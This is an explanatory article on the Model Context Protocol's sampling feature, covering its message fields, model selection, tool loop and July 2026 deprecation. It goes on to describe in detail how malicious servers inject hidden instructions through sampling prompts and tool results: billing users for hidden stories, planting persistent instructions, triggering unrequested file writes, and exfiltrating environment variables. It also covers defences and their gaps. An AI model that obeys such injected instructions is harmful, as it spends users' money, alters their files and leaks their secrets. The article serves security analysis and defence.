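# MCP sampling: how servers request model completions through the client

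## How a server asks for a completion

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside programs and data. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced it in November 2024 so that developers would no longer have to build a custom connection for every data source they wanted an assistant to read (Anthropic, *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, 2024). By July 2026, developers were downloading its main software libraries nearly half a billion times a month, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) release post.

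Sampling is an MCP feature that lets an outside program send a prompt to the application's language model and get back what the model writes, called a completion. The name comes from the way language models generate text, drawing each next piece at random from a range of likely ones. Sampling has been in the protocol from the start, but the maintainers deprecated it in the revision of 28 July 2026. It still works between programs that support it, but new software is not supposed to adopt it. The maintainers may remove it, though not before July 2027.

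### Hosts, clients and servers

The host is the application the user works in, such as a chat program or a code editor, and it has access to a language model. The server is an outside program. The host connects to each server through a separate client, which is part of the host. In an example from the architecture overview on the Model Context Protocol site, the editor Visual Studio Code creates one client when it connects to the server of Sentry, an error-tracking service, and a second when it connects to a server that reads local files. A server can run on the user's machine, as the file server does, or remotely, as the Sentry server does on Sentry's platform.

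A server can offer data, prompt templates, and tools. Tools are functions that the host's model can call, for instance to query a database or change a file, and most of what follows is about them.

In ordinary use, the host's model decides which tools to call, and the server responds. The client first fetches the server's list of tools, and the host combines the lists from all its servers for the model to see. When the model picks a tool, the host intercepts the call and the client sends it to the right server in a `tools/call` message. The server runs the function and returns the result. The host adds the result to the conversation, where the model reads it and continues. The Model Context Protocol page about tools describes this arrangement as "model-controlled".

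### What sampling reverses

Some tools need a language model. For example, a tool that summarises files needs one because ordinary code cannot write a decent summary. The server's developer could open an account with a model provider, store the account's secret API key on the server and pay for every call. With sampling, the server instead sends its prompt to the client, and the host's model answers it.

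Model Context Protocol's *Sampling* (2024), the first published version of the feature, argues for this design on the grounds that the server needs no API key and the client keeps control over model access, model choice and permissions. The server's developer also avoids tying it to one company's models. Providers charge by the token, roughly three quarters of an English word, and whoever pays for the host's model, usually the user or an employer, also pays for the tokens the server uses through sampling.

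So the server takes the initiative, and the client is supposed to keep the power to refuse.

### One request from start to finish

The official guide for the Ruby programming language, Model Context Protocol's *Sampling*, contains a small tool that fits the purpose. It receives a text, sends the model a request to summarise it in at most 500 tokens, and returns the summary. Suppose that a server offers a variant which reads the file itself, and that a user asks a code editor what a long log file contains. Under the revision of 25 November 2025 (revisions of MCP go by their dates, so this one is 2025-11-25), the exchange runs like this:

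1. The host's model picks the summarising tool, and the client sends the server a `tools/call` message with the name of the file.
2. The server reads the file. Before answering the call, it sends the client a sampling request, a message named `sampling/createMessage`, with the text of the file and an instruction to summarise it.
3. The client may show this request to the user, who can approve it, edit it or turn it down.
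4. The client passes the request to the model, and the model writes a summary.
5. The client may show the summary to the user, who can again approve or change it.
6. The client sends the summary to the server, along with the name of the model that wrote it and the reason why the model stopped.
7. The server finishes the original call by returning the summary as its tool result, and the host's model uses it to answer the user.

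If the user rejects the request at step 3, the client should return an error, and the server has to continue without a summary.

The host's model converses with the user and, as a separate job, writes the summary from a new list of messages that the server composed. This usefully keeps the long log file out of the main conversation, which receives only the summary. It also means that text chosen by the server reaches the user's model twice, first as a prompt and then as a tool result.

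### The fields of the request

MCP messages are written in JSON, a plain-text format of named fields. The sampling request for the log file could look like this:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 12,
  "method": "sampling/createMessage",
  "params": {
    "systemPrompt": "You summarise technical files in plain English.",
    "messages": [
      {
        "role": "user",
        "content": { "type": "text", "text": "Summarise this log: ..." }
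      }
    ],
    "modelPreferences": {
      "hints": [{ "name": "claude-3-sonnet" }, { "name": "claude" }],
      "costPriority": 0.8,
      "speedPriority": 0.6,
      "intelligencePriority": 0.3
    },
    "includeContext": "none",
    "maxTokens": 500
  }
}
```

The `messages` list is the prompt itself. Each message has a role, either `user` or `assistant`, and content, which can be text, an image or audio. The `user` role marks the side of the conversation that the model should respond to. The name is a little misleading, because in a sampling request the server writes that side. A server can also include `assistant` messages, which the model treats as its own earlier turns.

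The optional `systemPrompt` holds standing instructions for the model, separate from the messages. The Model Context Protocol's current specification page, *Sampling*, allows the client to change or drop it without telling the server. The client may do the same with `temperature`, which sets how random the output is, and with a few other technical settings.

Every request must include `maxTokens`, and the client must respect it. Five hundred tokens is about 375 words. The field limits only the model's output, not the length of the prompt, which the server also controls and the provider also bills for.

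The `includeContext` field has caused the most trouble. Its value `thisServer` asks the client to add context from the server that sent the request, and `allServers` asks for context from every server connected to the host. The default, `none`, adds nothing. The specification never defined precisely what "context" covers, and a client that followed `allServers` literally could expose one server's private data to another. The client may therefore narrow the field or ignore it without notice. Since the 2025-11-25 revision, servers should not use `thisServer` or `allServers` unless the client has declared support for them, and the maintainers have since deprecated both values. The sample request on the current Model Context Protocol page still contains `thisServer`.

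### How the client chooses a model

A server can state preferences about which model to use but cannot require a particular one, because the host may not have it. The `hints` are fragments of model names in order of preference, and the client looks for available models whose names contain them. The three priorities are numbers from 0 to 1. A high `costPriority` favours cheaper models, a high `speedPriority` favours faster ones, and a high `intelligencePriority` favours more capable ones.

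If a host has only Google's Gemini models, neither hint in the request above matches anything. The client may then look for an equivalent from another company. In the maintainers' example, a client maps the hint for Claude Sonnet to `gemini-1.5-pro`, a model of similar ability. (The model names in these examples date from 2024.) But the log summary request gives cost a much higher priority than intelligence, so a client could just as reasonably pick a smaller and cheaper Gemini model. The specification has no formula for weighing the three numbers against each other or against the hints, so two clients with the same models can choose differently and both comply. The server finds out afterwards which model was used, from the `model` field of the answer.

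### The tool loop

For its first year, sampling could produce only plain completions. A server that wanted the model to look something up partway through had to describe its functions in the prompt and then extract the model's function requests from the returned text. *Sampling With Tools* (Chafik, 2025) proposed a proper mechanism for this as SEP-1577, and the maintainers adopted it in the 2025-11-25 revision. A SEP, or Specification Enhancement Proposal, is the document contributors use to propose a change to MCP.

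A sampling request can now include tool definitions. Model Context Protocol's *Sampling* (2025) gives an example in which a server asks about the weather in Paris and London and supplies one tool, `get_weather`. The model responds with two tool calls, one for each city, each with its own identifier, and the response gives `toolUse` as the reason for stopping. The server runs the function for each city, then sends a second sampling request containing the whole exchange so far and the two results. The model then writes a comparison of the two cities.

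The server runs these tools, which need not be among those it offers to the host. It also runs the loop, which can continue for as long as the model keeps calling tools. The server controls tool use with a field named `toolChoice`: `auto` lets the model decide, `required` forces at least one tool call, and `none` forbids them, which is useful for forcing a final answer in the last round. Developers also use `required` to get structured output. For example, if the only available tool takes a name and a date, the model has to return a name and a date in exactly the form the tool specifies.

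In the tool loop, every tool call needs a result with the same identifier before the conversation continues, and a message with tool results may contain nothing else. The format is this strict so that it can be translated into the interfaces of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which each represent tool results differently.

The loop makes sampling much more useful but review more tiresome. With a plain summary, there are two points at which the user can review something. The weather example has four: the first request, the tool calls, the follow-up request and the final answer. Each further round adds two more and resends a longer history at the user's expense.

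Chafik also listed several possible extensions outside the scope of the proposal. In one, clients would let the model use tools from other servers while it answers a sampling request. Chafik listed the risk to privacy as the drawback, because a user who approved an email tool by mistake would give the requesting server access to private mail.

### What is mandatory and what is only recommended

The specification marks its rules with fixed words. "Must" is binding. "Should" is a recommendation that a developer can set aside for good reason, and "may" leaves the matter open. Sorted that way, the main rules for sampling look like this:

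| Rule | Applies to | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Declare support for sampling | Client | Must |
| Declare support for tools in sampling before receiving requests with tools | Client | Must |
| Respect `maxTokens` | Client | Must |
| Match every tool call with a result | Server | Must |
| Handle sensitive data "appropriately" | Both | Must |
| Keep a person in the loop who can deny requests | Client | Should |
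| Let the user view and edit the prompt | Client | Should |
| Show the answer to the user before the server gets it | Client | Should |
| Limit how often a server can send requests | Client | Should |
| Limit the number of rounds in a tool loop | Both | Should |
| Respect the model hints | Client | Should |
| Follow `systemPrompt` and `includeContext` as sent | Client | May ignore |

The binding rules mostly ensure that the two programs can interpret each other's messages. Nearly all the protections for the user are recommendations, so a client that forwards each request to the model without showing it to anyone breaks no "must". The one binding rule about sensitive data requires handling it "appropriately" but does not define the word. The maintainers also let each host's developers decide the form of any approval screen.

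The declaration of support is the firmest protection on the list, though an indirect one. A client that never declares sampling should never receive a sampling request, so a host's developer can avoid these requests by not implementing the feature.

### How delivery changed in July 2026

Up to the 2025-11-25 revision, a server requested sampling by sending the client a separate message while the original tool call stayed open. Körbächer (2026), in *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests*, described this as a call that "borrowed the client's model". This works well on one machine, but it is awkward for a remote server with many users, as Roth, McCaffrey and Zimmerman explained in *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026), the proposal behind the new method.

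Such a server usually runs as several identical copies, and a load balancer spreads incoming messages among them. Copy A receives the tool call, sends its request to the client and waits. The client's answer arrives as a new message, and the load balancer may send it to copy B, which has no record of the call. The operator can fix this with a database that all the copies share, which is expensive, or by tying each user to one copy, which loses everything when that copy fails. Copy A also has to hold a connection open while it waits, possibly for days if a person must respond.

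Under the 2026-07-28 revision the server no longer sends a request of its own. It answers the tool call with a result that says, in effect, "not finished":

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 4,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "input_required",
    "inputRequests": {
      "log_summary": {
        "method": "sampling/createMessage",
        "params": { "messages": [ ... ], "maxTokens": 500 }
      }
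    },
    "requestState": "..."
  }
}
```

That ends the first call. The client extracts the sampling request, applies any review it has, and gets a completion from the model. It then repeats the original tool call under a new `id`, with the completion in the `inputResponses` field under the label the server chose, here `log_summary`. Any copy of the server can handle the repeated call. If the server needs to keep information between the two calls, it puts that information in `requestState`, which the client must send back unchanged and without trying to read it. Because a client could still tamper with the string, Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* requires servers to treat it as potentially hostile input and to verify it wherever tampering could do real harm.

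Refusal is now simpler because no copy of the server is waiting. If the user says no, the client can just not repeat the call. A tool loop is now one tool call repeated several times, each time with the model's latest output attached. The official Python client stops after ten such rounds by default, according to Model Context Protocol's *Multi-round-trip requests*. Clients also now declare their support for sampling with every message instead of once at the start of a connection.

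A related rule limits when a server may ask for a completion. Earlier revisions only recommended that a server's requests relate to something the client had started. The group that maintains MCP's transport layer made this mandatory in Model Context Protocol's *Require Server requests to be associated with a Client request* (2026), also known as SEP-2260. A background process that asks for a completion every minute, with no call from the client, now breaks the rules. The practical effect was small, because the group's search of GitHub found only one program that worked this way, and it belonged to the proposal's author. Roth and colleagues' proposal then limited these requests further, and in the published revision a server can ask for a completion only when the client calls a tool, reads a resource or fetches a prompt template.

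This makes sampling requests clearer to users, since each one now follows from something they or their model did. It does not restrict what the prompt may contain. A malicious server has to wait until the model calls one of its tools, but that will probably happen soon.

### Why deprecation itself changed nothing on the wire

The 2026-07-28 revision deprecated sampling and also changed how it is delivered, so the old free-standing request stopped working. *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging* (SEP-2577; Van Gent, 2026) can seem to contradict this, because it states that "wire-level behavior is unchanged" during the deprecation period, meaning that the messages between client and server stay the same.

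The deprecation of sampling and the change in how its requests are delivered come from separate proposals. Van Gent's proposal adds deprecation warnings to the documentation and code without changing the messages. The proposal by Roth and colleagues moves sampling requests into "input required" results. It does the same for elicitation, the feature by which a server asks the user for information, which the maintainers have not deprecated. Sampling requests would therefore have moved even without the deprecation.

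The Python library's guide, Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated features*, explains that the old call's behavior depends on which revision the two programs agree to use. Under 2025-11-25 or earlier, the call still works but triggers a warning. Under 2026-07-28, it triggers the warning and then fails, because there is no longer a channel to carry it. The request's contents are now sent inside the new kind of result, and the client handles them with the same code as before.

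Van Gent's assurance that no existing software would break is therefore true of the deprecation but not of the revision as a whole. A server that sends free-standing sampling requests needs rewriting before it can use the new revision. A connection under an older revision cannot carry an "input required" result, so a server that supports both old and new clients has to check the revision each time and use the matching method.

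## What Unit 42 showed a malicious server could do

The server writes the whole prompt in a sampling request, so a dishonest server can add malicious instructions. This is a form of prompt injection, the placing of instructions in text a model reads to make it act against the user's wishes. Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, tried this on a widely used coding assistant and described three attacks that worked.

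The article appeared in early December 2025. OffSeq's database of security threats listed it on 6 December as very recent, under the title *New Prompt Injection Attack Vectors Through MCP Sampling*. Some later accounts misreport the study. The security vendor Aviatrix dated it to early 2024, before MCP existed, and wrote that real attackers had used the method. Dumbris (2026), in *MCP Server-Initiated Sampling*, credited Unit 42 with four attacks.

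### The threat model and the test

Unit 42 assumed that the host, client and model all work as intended and that only the server is malicious. The server's developer may have built it to attack users, or an attacker may have taken over an honest server later, for example by tampering with software it depends on. The study does not cover how a user comes to install such a server, or ordinary software flaws such as memory errors and broken encryption. Every attack starts with the malicious server already connected.

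The researchers built their server from Anthropic's "everything" server, a demonstration program that exercises all the features of MCP. They gave it a working tool named `code_summarizer`, which takes a piece of code, sends the model a fixed summary prompt through sampling and returns the summary. The tool appears to the host's model as an ordinary code summariser. The researchers connected the server to a copilot, an AI assistant inside a code editor, and asked it to summarise the "everything" server's main source file. For each attack, they added a different hidden instruction to the summary prompt.

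All three attacks begin when the user asks for a summary and the copilot calls the tool, so the 2026 rule that ties every sampling request to a call from the client would not have stopped them.

Unit 42 did not name the copilot, saying that other products with sampling could have the same weakness. This is fair to the vendor, but it prevents outsiders from repeating the test on the same product or checking whether the vendor has since changed it.

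These proofs of concept show only that the attacks can work. Unit 42 gives no success rates, so the hidden instructions may have worked every time or only after many attempts. It also reports no victims. In later work on prompt injection through web pages, by contrast, Unit 42 listed websites that already carried hostile instructions for AI agents in March 2026, including one with instructions to send $5,000 to an attacker's account.

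Palo Alto Networks also has a commercial interest in the subject. The sampling article advertises the company's services for protecting AI systems, and Unit 42 names two of them, Prisma AIRS and the AI Security Assessment, in an article on coding assistants. That interest is not a reason to dismiss the screenshots, but the sampling article's claims about possible impact go well beyond what the researchers tried.

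### A hidden story at the user's expense

In the first attack, the server added a request for a fictional story to the end of the summary prompt. The model wrote both the summary and the story, and the client sent both to the server. The user saw only the summary. Unit 42 put the extra output at about 1,000 words, all billed to the user.

The server returned the model's full answer, including the story, as its tool result, but the copilot condensed that result before showing it, so the story stayed hidden. A user could have found it in the server's raw console output, which most people have no reason to open. Unit 42 acknowledges that another host might show the full text or warn about it.

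That caveat is right for the server Unit 42 built, but a more careful attacker would not need the copilot to hide the story. The server receives the completion before it returns the tool result, so it can remove the story and return only the summary. Even a host that displayed the full tool result would then not reveal the story. The user could still catch it by reviewing the sampling request or the completion, which the specification recommends but does not require. Unit 42 does not describe any such review in the copilot it tested.

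A single story costs very little. At three quarters of a word per token, 1,000 words come to about 1,300 tokens. If a developer uses the tool 50 times a day, the stories add about 65,000 output tokens a day. Providers usually set prices per million tokens, so the daily loss is

65,000 ÷ 1,000,000 × *P* = 0.065 × *P*,

where *P* is the price of a million output tokens. As an illustration, take a price of $10, a round number and not any provider's actual rate. The developer would lose 65 cents a day, or $19.50 over 30 days. A company with 1,000 such developers would lose $650 a day, which someone would probably notice, though perhaps not soon.

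The real loss could be larger. If the server leaves the story in its tool result, the host's model processes it as input, and the user pays for those tokens too. The server also sets `maxTokens`, so it can request far more than 1,000 words unless the client sets its own limit.

The server could as easily have requested text that is useful to an attacker, such as spam, translations or code, instead of a fictional story. The client would have returned it at the user's expense. Unit 42 lists such "unauthorized or external workloads" among the risks, although it demonstrated only the story.

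### A copilot that talked like a pirate

In the second attack, the server used hidden text to tell the model to include a further instruction in its answer, meant to govern the rest of the conversation. The model included it, and the server returned the answer as its tool result. The instruction then entered the main conversation along with the summary.

The user then asked the copilot to suggest improvements to the code without using any tools. The copilot gave eight suggestions in pirate speak. It was no longer calling the malicious server, but the model could still read the instruction in the conversation. Unit 42 concludes that such an injection can affect the entire session, though its published example shows only one follow-up answer.

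Pirate speak is harmless and easy to spot, so it makes a good demonstration. A real attacker would want an instruction whose effect the user might never notice, such as one that makes the model regularly recommend a particular software package. Unit 42 did not test an instruction of that kind. Such a test would have been more informative, because a model that follows an instruction to talk like a pirate may still refuse to do something harmful.

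### A file nobody asked for

The third attack made the copilot write a file to the user's computer. The hidden instruction told the model to save its answer with `writeFile`, a tool that writes text to a local file. The copilot produced the summary and also saved the complete answer to `tmp.txt`. It mentioned the file within the text of the summary, where the user could easily miss it.

It is unclear what triggered the tool call. Unit 42 writes that the hidden instruction caused the model to call `writeFile`, but the protocol does not give a model the host's tools while it answers a sampling request. Until the revision of 25 November 2025, less than two weeks before the article, a sampling request could not define any tools. More likely, the completion carried the instruction back in the tool result, and the copilot's model then acted on it in the main conversation. One of Unit 42's screenshots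 fits this explanation because it shows a command to invoke `writeFile` together with the request for a summary.

In its general description of MCP, Unit 42 includes a prompt that asks the user before a tool runs, but it reports that the file write happened without explicit consent. It also does not explain whether this copilot never asks or whether the researchers had approved the tool in advance.

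The choice of tool also weakens the demonstration. The malicious server itself supplied `writeFile`, so it could already write to the user's disk and could have saved a file while pretending to summarise, without a model's help. Unit 42 notes that the tool could instead belong to another server, such as the commonly used filesystem server, but did not demonstrate this. That attack would matter more, because a hostile server with no access to the user's files could get the user's copilot to change them.

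### The same attacks without sampling

The pirate instruction reached the copilot's main conversation inside a tool result, and the instruction to write a file probably did too. But the server writes its own tool results, so it could have put the same sentences there without first asking the model to produce them.

Other researchers treat this as an attack in its own right. *MCP-SafetyBench* (2025), a set of safety tests for models that use MCP servers, lists it as "Function Return Injection". Ashkenazi (2025), in *Is your AI safe?*, an analysis for the security company CyberArk, sketches an example that doesn't use sampling. An apparently legitimate weather server passes on text from a second, hidden server. The text contains the forecast and an instruction to call one of the weather server's tools with the user's environment variables, settings that often include secret keys. If the model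 follows the instruction, the attacker gets the keys.

Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* (2025) points out that the client fetches a server's tool descriptions when it connects and adds them to the model's context. A hostile server can therefore hide an instruction in a tool's description, which may influence the model before anyone uses the tool.

A host that switched off sampling would have blocked the hidden story, but an attacker could still have tried the pirate instruction and the file write with small changes. Unit 42 did not compare these direct versions with the sampling attacks, so its results don't show whether they would have worked as well on this copilot.

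Sampling may give a malicious server an advantage over tool results because of how the text is labeled. *Breaking the Protocol* (2026) argues that a server's sampling prompt reaches the model in the same form as a user's message, because the server can give it the `user` role. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly treats sampling as a channel for direct injection, and instructions in returned tool data as indirect injection. If a model trusts its user more than its tools, it may follow an instruction in a sampling request that it would ignore in a tool result.

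In practice this advantage looks narrow. The `user` label applies only while the model answers the sampling request. Unless the client adds context or tools, that request contains only what the server put there, so the attacker has little to steal or change. Once the server returns the answer to the main conversation, the answer is an ordinary tool result.

*Breaking the Protocol* also reports that the hosts Claude Desktop, Cursor and Continue do not indicate on screen that a message came from a server through sampling. This is weak evidence because, according to Ashkenazi, Claude Desktop did not yet support sampling in June 2025, and a host without sampling has no such messages to label.

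The clearer advantage of sampling for an attacker is that the client normally returns the completion to the server. An instruction in an ordinary tool result can make the host's model write a long story, but the story appears in the user's conversation. To obtain it, the attacker has to persuade the model to send it somewhere, usually through another tool call. The theft of model output therefore depends on sampling much more than the other two attacks do.

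An attacker could also use sampling to prepare an ordinary prompt injection. A server could test several wordings on the user's own model, read the answers, and put only the most effective wording in its tool result. Unit 42 did not try this, and a client that showed each request to the user would make the testing hard to hide.

A malicious server could also use sampling to steal private data. In another of Ashkenazi's scenarios, a server sends a very long sampling prompt asking for a story, with a request buried in it to include the user's environment variables. The user approves the prompt without reading it all. The model gets the variables through a command-line tool that the user had earlier set to "Always allow", and the story it sends back to the attacker contains them. The attack is hypothetical and depends on many conditions. The hardest to meet is that the host must let the model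 use other servers' tools while it answers a sampling request, the extension that Chafik left out of the 2025 proposal.

Unit 42 also lists data theft as a possible effect of its attacks, but none of its three demonstrations took private data from the user.

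## Safeguards and the measured risk

The official security advice on sampling has changed little since the feature appeared. The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol page keeps all five points from the November 2024 version and adds two about tool loops. Unit 42 recommends a longer and more specific set of defences, but does not report testing them against its own three attacks.

### Declaring support

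The first safeguard is the client's declaration of support, which applies before the server sends any request. A server may not rely on a feature the client has not declared. According to *MCP Clients*, an unofficial guide on modelcontextprotocol.info, a server that cannot work without an undeclared feature must return an error.

A malicious server could ignore the rule, but a client with no code for sampling would not pass the server's prompt to a model. In the official Python library, a client declares sampling only if the application's developer has supplied a function to handle it. The guide's author connected a test server to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, in October 2026 and found that it did not declare sampling. The absence of sampling support rules out only one of Unit 42's three attacks, the hidden story.

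The sampling declaration covers only plain sampling, tool use and added context. It cannot express limits such as summaries only or at most ten requests an hour. Unit 42 recommends declarations that limit what servers can request, which would need more detail than the protocol has. Because each server has its own client, a host could offer sampling to a trusted server and withhold it from the rest, though the specification does not require this.

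### Reviewing the prompt

User review, which the specification only recommends, could have stopped all three of Unit 42's attacks, because each prompt contained the malicious instruction.

But the prompt also contained a whole source file. A user who asks for a summary to avoid reading a file is unlikely to read it in an approval window. After twenty harmless requests, many people will click "Allow" without looking. *Breaking the Protocol* calls this alert fatigue and recommends studying how often users read such prompts.

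For this stage, Unit 42 recommends software checks. The client would scan for phrases like "You are now", text that imitates system instructions, invisible characters, and Base64, an encoding that turns readable text into a string of letters and digits. This would catch crude injections but miss a polite request to add a short story after the summary, which contains none of these.

Unit 42 also recommends strict templates that separate the user's content from the server's additions. This is hard for a client to enforce because it receives a finished list of messages that doesn't mark which words came from the user's file and which the server wrote.

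A language model, rather than a list of patterns, can do the filtering. In *COPEX*, Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2026) tested such a guard model on eight kinds of MCP attack, none of which used sampling. The guard checked the user's task, the tool descriptions and the tool results. Across four models, it reduced the average success rate of the attacks from 80.6% to 41.2%. It stopped every attack in which a server changed its list of tools after connecting, but made almost no difference to attacks that used tool descriptions to get the model to make unnecessary calls. Each figure for a single attack and model comes from only five runs, so small differences mean little.

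*When MCP Servers Attack* (Zhao, Liu et al., 2025) reports a similar weakness in a scanner that uses a language model to inspect a server's code and configuration. The scanner detected all ten servers with malicious start-up code, but only two of the ten whose tools returned harmful text. A filter for sampling prompts would have the same difficulty as the scanner had with harmful text, because the attack is written in ordinary language.

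### Limits and separation from the conversation

The server chooses `maxTokens`, so the client has to set any useful limit. Unit 42 suggests limits based on task type, and alerts for unusually long or frequent requests.

A ceiling of 500 tokens, the figure in the Ruby guide's summary tool, would have prevented Unit 42's story, which took about 1,300 tokens on top of the summary. It would not have affected the other two attacks, because an instruction to talk like a pirate fits in one sentence. Choosing the ceiling is difficult because a long file may need a long summary, and the client must rely on the server's description of the task.

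The recommended limits on request frequency and on the number of rounds in a tool loop would contain a server that constantly requests completions. They do little against the hidden story, because it was attached to a request the user wanted.

By default, the model sees nothing from the conversation when handling a sampling request. According to the current Model Context Protocol page, the list of messages also should not be retained between separate requests. Unit 42 likewise advises clients to block access to the conversation history.

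Keeping the main conversation out of the sampling request is a good defence against theft of private data, because a model cannot reveal what it has not seen. However, it would not have stopped any of Unit 42's demonstrations. The pirate instruction, for example, passed from the sampling answer into the main conversation, and withholding the conversation from the request does not prevent that.

### Reviewing the answer and the tool calls

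The specification recommends that users review the model's answer before the server receives it. A user who did so would have noticed the fictional story and could have withheld it, but would still have paid for it because the model had already written it.

For the same stage, Unit 42 recommends a filter that removes instruction-like phrases, such as "For all future requests", and flags unexpected tool calls and links to malicious sites. The pirate instruction was in the answer, so either a person or a filter could have caught it. A server could get around both by requesting a clean summary, letting it pass review, and then adding the instruction to the tool result, which the server writes itself. The host therefore has to check tool results too. In 2025, Zhao and colleagues tested harmful tool results on Claude Desktop, the code editor Cursor and a host they built from open-source software.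 The attack succeeded in every trial, and they concluded that the hosts did not filter tool results at all.

The last safeguard is approval of tool calls, which the specification suggests within a tool loop and Unit 42 recommends for any tool execution. A question like "Allow `writeFile` to create `tmp.txt`?" is much easier to judge than a long prompt, and it would have given the user a fair chance to stop the third attack.

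User approval fails as a safeguard when the user has already chosen "Always allow" or is never asked. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) examined the source code of MCP servers and ran host software against a harmless test server. Its sample included servers whose destructive tools "fail open", meaning they run even when the approval check is missing or doesn't work.

### Approval in VS Code and Copilot CLI

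GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, supports sampling in VS Code and in its command-line version, Copilot CLI, which share the software that runs the assistant. According to VS Code's *Integrate MCP servers with Copilot*, Copilot handles sampling only during an active turn, while it is working for the user, and "with per-server approval". In Autopilot mode, where Copilot keeps working without stopping for the user, the server must already be approved.

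GitHub added sampling to Copilot CLI in March 2026. Its release note, *npm @github/copilot 1.0.13-0*, mentions "user approval via a new review prompt". In *Copilot CLI Weekly*, a developer's account of the release, Flores writes that the user approves each request. The later VS Code wording suggests that the user approves each server instead.

Approving each request gives users a chance to see the hidden instruction. If they approve the server only once, they have decided only that they trust a code summariser, and every later prompt may go through unseen. Unit 42's threat model also includes honest servers that an attacker later takes over, and one early approval gives no protection against those.

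VS Code's older system, the Local harness, also lets users restrict which models a server may use and open a log of its sampling requests. Users could have seen the hidden story in that log, but only afterwards. VS Code will drop the Local harness in February 2027. According to VS Code's documentation, these controls do not apply to sampling in the newer system.

Tool calls have their own permissions. VS Code's guidance to server developers is not to assume that every call prompts the user. In Copilot CLI, the command `/allow-all`, also called `/yolo`, grants all permissions for tools, file paths and web addresses, according to GitHub's *Command-line commands*. A call to `writeFile` would then probably run without prompting the user. GitHub's *cli command reference* also lists `--deny-tool`, which blocks a named tool without asking, and `--disable-mcp-server`, which switches off a whole server.

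Approval systems can also have bugs. Releasebot's *Copilot CLI Updates & Release Notes* lists one that GitHub has fixed. If an MCP server had the same name as one of Copilot's built-in permission types, approving the server's tools could also approve Copilot's own requests, such as shell commands. A malicious developer could have suggested such a name in the installation instructions.

### A success rate for sampling attacks

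Unit 42 showed that its attacks could work but not how often. Maloyan and Namiot tried to measure this in *Breaking the Protocol*, published in January 2026. They ran 847 attack scenarios on three models from 2024. They adapted 710 of the scenarios from two existing test sets for AI agents and wrote the other 137 for two features of MCP, sampling and the use of several servers at once.

Sampling attacks succeeded in 67.2% of cases, the highest rate of the four attack types in the study:

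| Model | Attack succeeded | Private context taken | Effect lasted into later sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 72.1% | 61.2% | 44.6% |
| GPT-4o | 71.4% | 53.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.3% | 42.1% | 31.7% |

These rates are high, but it is unclear what they measure. Maloyan and Namiot do not report how many of the 137 scenarios used sampling, whether the test client asked anyone to approve sampling requests, or what context it added to them. A server can take private context only if the client gives the model access to it, so the middle column depends heavily on what the client made available. The last column is also puzzling, because a sampling request ends with its answer and the paper does not explain how the effect reached a later session.

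The study's main claim is that MCP itself makes attacks more successful. Maloyan and Namiot tested this by comparing MCP with the same tools connected directly. Sampling has no such comparison because a directly connected tool has no equivalent feature, so the 67.2% figure for sampling can't support the claim. The other results don't quite match the abstract, which gives an increase of 23–41%, while the results table lists increases of 16.6, 23.7 and 41.6 percentage points.

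The paper also misstates which side declares the `sampling` capability. In MCP the client declares it, but the paper's example shows a server doing so, and the paper warns that a server could use sampling without having declared it. The sampling attacks probably did not run on the three hosts whose screens the paper checked, since the protocol's official client list of May 2026 shows no sampling support for any of them.

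The results probably show that 2024 models often obeyed malicious sampling prompts in a test client of unknown design. They don't measure how likely an attack is to succeed against someone using a real product.

### AttestMCP

Maloyan and Namiot also propose an extension to the protocol, AttestMCP. Companies such as Anthropic and Cursor would sign certificates that list what each server may do. Every message would carry a code, computed with a secret key, that proves which server sent it and that nobody altered it. Sampling requests would carry a label with their origin, so the client could tell a server's prompt from the user's. The host would ask the user before data moved from one server to another.

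AttestMCP reduced the overall attack success rate from 52.8% to 12.4%, and the rate for sampling attacks from 67.2% to 11.3%. It typically added 8.3 milliseconds per message, which is negligible compared with the time a model takes to answer.

The fall for sampling is hard to explain from AttestMCP's design. A client already knows which server sent a request, because it connects to only one. Proof of origin does not make a prompt safe, and Maloyan and Namiot concede that AttestMCP does not stop a properly certified server from sending malicious content. Unit 42's summariser would be such a server if it had a certificate that allowed sampling. Perhaps the test server had no such certificate, or the models were less likely to follow labelled prompts. Maloyan and Namiot did not test the parts separately, so there is no way to tell. The certificates could still be useful, because they would give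 hosts the per-server limits on sampling that the current declaration lacks.

The results for attacks that pass from one server to another are also inconsistent. Maloyan and Namiot state that AttestMCP asks the user about such transfers by default, and with that setting 31.7% of attacks succeeded and agents completed 87.4% of their tasks. But the 8.7% they report for AttestMCP comes from a stricter setting, which blocks all transfers and lets agents complete only 61.8% of tasks. Achieving the overall 12.4% may therefore reduce usefulness more than the paper suggests. That figure also depends on users reading the approval prompts carefully, and Maloyan and Namiot tried no attacks designed to get around AttestMCP.

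### Tests on newer models

No published study appears to have measured sampling attacks on models from 2026. Zhao and colleagues list "sampling abuse" as one kind of attack hidden in a tool's code. They report a 100% success rate for that category on 2025 models, but give no separate figure for sampling. They attribute the category's success rate to hosts that let extra malicious code run undetected.

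Birhan and colleagues tested recent models on 25 types of attack, none of which involve sampling. The attack most similar to Unit 42's pirate demonstration puts malicious content in a tool's response. It succeeded in 20% of trials on Claude Opus 4.7, 46.7% on GPT-5.5, and 100% on both Gemini 3.1 and Grok 4.3. So the choice of model probably matters a lot once an instruction is in a tool result. It is not known whether the same models would resist an instruction in a sampling prompt, where it looks like the user's own request.

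Attack success rates from general tests of AI agents can't substitute for measurements of sampling itself. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), which had models attack one another, found an overall attack success rate of 7.9% against Claude Opus 4.6, but the same model failed in 9 of 15 attempts in a scenario where it had to protect a secret. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) tested models from 2024 and newer ones against malicious tools offered by web pages. Attacks that relied on misleading descriptions were less successful against the newer models in some cases, while attacks that exploited the way pages register tools still worked almost every time. Sampling combines persuasive text with a channel that the protocol provides, so neither trend can be assumed to apply to it.

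## Why few clients implemented sampling, and why it was deprecated

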